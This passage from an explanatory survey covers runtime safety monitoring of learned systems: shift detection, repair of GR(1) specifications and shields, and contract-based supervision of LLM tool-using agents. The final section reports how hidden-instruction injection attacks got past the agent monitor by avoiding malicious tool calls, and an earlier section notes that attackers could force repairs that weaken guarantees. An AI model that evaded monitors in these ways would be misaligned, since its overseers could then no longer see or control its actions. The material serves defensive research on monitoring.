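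They propose to monitor safety directly and to help the network recover. Their example of a safety monitor is the one with the self-adjusting allowance for prediction error, which raises an alarm when the predicted margin is smaller than the allowance. Its predictor of the system's next states keeps learning during operation, which made the alarms more precise in tests. On simulated vehicles, the monitor caught most violations in good time even after a shift, but it is still too slow to run in real time.

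One example of recovery is a program that applies a sequence of operations to the images entering a classifier, such as removing noise or evening out the contrast. It was trained by reinforcement learning to choose operations that bring the images closer to the classifier's training data, so the classifier needs no retraining. In tests with changed weather and corrupted images, the program restored part of the accuracy that image classifiers had lost.

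The first objection applies to the braking car. With the threshold of 39 m, the car stops safely in fog that lengthens every estimate by 12 m, so a detector that stopped it on every foggy morning would achieve nothing. The second objection is weaker if the car has a fallback, since abstaining then means braking. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, though, so frequent false alarms would still do harm.

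Detecting a shift has advantages that a safety monitor lacks. If a safety monitor predicts the margin from the camera's estimates, errors in those estimates carry over into its predictions, whereas a monitor that examines the images may detect a problem with them. Zheng and colleagues add that a shift can invalidate the tests on which an alarm limit is based before anything dangerous happens. Detection can also give the car time to slow down before any obstacle is in view. The adaptive allowance in Lin and Lee's safety monitor controls the share of wrong predictions only over a long period, so the errors may still cluster in the first minutes of fog.

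Mitsch suggests an intermediate method, which compares the safety margins observed in training with those in use. A difference may reveal unknown operating conditions even if no margin is negative yet. If the car usually stopped 2 m from obstacles in training and now stops within half a metre of them, engineers should investigate, even though it has hit nothing. The comparison requires a reliable measurement of the final gap.

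### What no detector can do

A shift can raise the alarm probability of any detector of unfamiliar inputs by at most the total variation distance, which was 0.29 for the rise in foggy approaches from 1% to 30%. A detector that raised an alarm on 1% of summer approaches can therefore do so on at most 30% of those in November. The remaining approaches, at least 70%, are clear and look like those in summer.

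Engineers need to observe many approaches to recognise that the mix has changed. Ten or more foggy approaches in 100 would occur less than one time in a million at the old rate, but are almost certain at the new rate. Counting foggy approaches therefore reveals the shift reliably, but only after the car has completed those approaches.

A second limit is that a detector trained only on familiar images cannot distinguish rare inputs from new kinds of input. Suppose the training data contain no yellow lorry, and one appears on the road. It may be a rare vehicle from the same traffic as before, or a model that has just gone on sale. The training images are the same in both cases, so no method of learning from them can show which it is. A detector has to rely on some assumption about which differences matter, such as those in colour or shape, and it may miss any others. An attacker who knows how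 the detector works can search for a pattern that misleads the network without raising an alarm.

### Repairing the specification during operation

A fallback deals with the immediate danger, but if an assumption was wrong from the start, the monitor will keep raising alarms. Researchers have therefore built programs that rewrite a GR(1) specification while the system is running.

Benjamin (2020), in *Learning policies for specification updates at runtime*, proposes checking the assumptions at every step but revising them only after repeated violations. If a single unusual event triggered a revision, normal behaviour might violate the new assumption, and the specification would switch back and forth. Designers can also exempt assumptions they are sure of. Assumptions such as "the road keeps becoming clear" are harder to check, because no finite observation can refute them.

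The repair procedure of Georgescu and colleagues starts when a monitor finds a violation.

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
3. If not, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could defeat any controller, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees.
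4. The tool builds a new shield from the result.

One of their examples is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict. The repaired specification requires pumping at high water only if there is no methane.

A fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees kept the network within them throughout training, but the network failed every test in which the assumption broke. With the adaptive shield, the network passed every test and earned nearly the same reward. However, passing meant meeting the repaired guarantees, so the mine may still flood while the methane persists. In a second study, a submarine in a video game began to use oxygen twice as fast as assumed. The repaired shield dropped the requirement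 to reach some of the depths, and the submarine never ran out of oxygen.

The system pauses normal operation during a repair, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that the exchange between learner and synthesis tool can become slow for large specifications. A pump can wait for the repair, but a car travelling at 20 m/s keeps moving, so a fallback would have to handle the current approach and the repair could help only with later ones. Repair also creates a security risk, because an attacker who can cause violations can trigger changes that weaken the guarantees. The researchers' long-term goals include extending the method to adversarial settings.

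Several repairs are usually possible, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* examines which to prefer. In one example, an arbiter decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. It must eventually grant every request, never serve both devices at once, and grant nothing while the connection is locked. The specification assumes that the connection is never locked. When a lock occurred, an earlier method deleted both this assumption and the guarantee against grants during a lock.

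The paper gives two alternatives that keep every guarantee. One assumes that the connection is never locked while a device has access, and the other that every lock eventually ends. A weakness of the first is that it allows a lock to last forever, in which case the arbiter cannot both grant requests and obey the guarantee against grants during a lock. It could meet the specification only vacuously, by granting access during the lock and so making the assumption false. Under the second assumption, the arbiter can wait for the lock to end. In all five case studies, the new method found repairs that kept all the original guarantees.

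### Contract status for language-model agents

A monitor can also record whether each contract still applies. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, do this for agents that use a language model to operate software tools, for example to issue refunds. At any moment, each contract has one of three values:

- IDLE: the assumption has failed for good.
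- FAIL: the guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not.
- ACTIVE: neither has happened, though the agent may still owe an action.

The distinction helps an operator see whether the agent or its surroundings caused a problem. During operation, the monitor blocks a tool call before it can violate a contract. But when the same program scores a finished recording, a failed assumption takes precedence even if the guarantee failed first, so an agent that issued a forbidden refund before the approval service broke down would count as IDLE. Abadi and Lamport's earlier wording, "E implies M", had the same flaw.

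In simulated customer-service tasks, the agent handled 98% of forbidden requests correctly with the monitor and 32% without it. It completed 90% of permitted tasks with the monitor and 91% without it. When the rules were written into its instructions instead, the agent handled 94% of forbidden requests correctly but completed only 64% of permitted tasks. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, whose software they built on.

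The monitor can check only what passes through the tools. In recorded attacks that hid instructions in the data an agent reads, the monitor reduced the success rate from 18% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, for instance because the attacker only wanted to distract the agent or influence its written reply.
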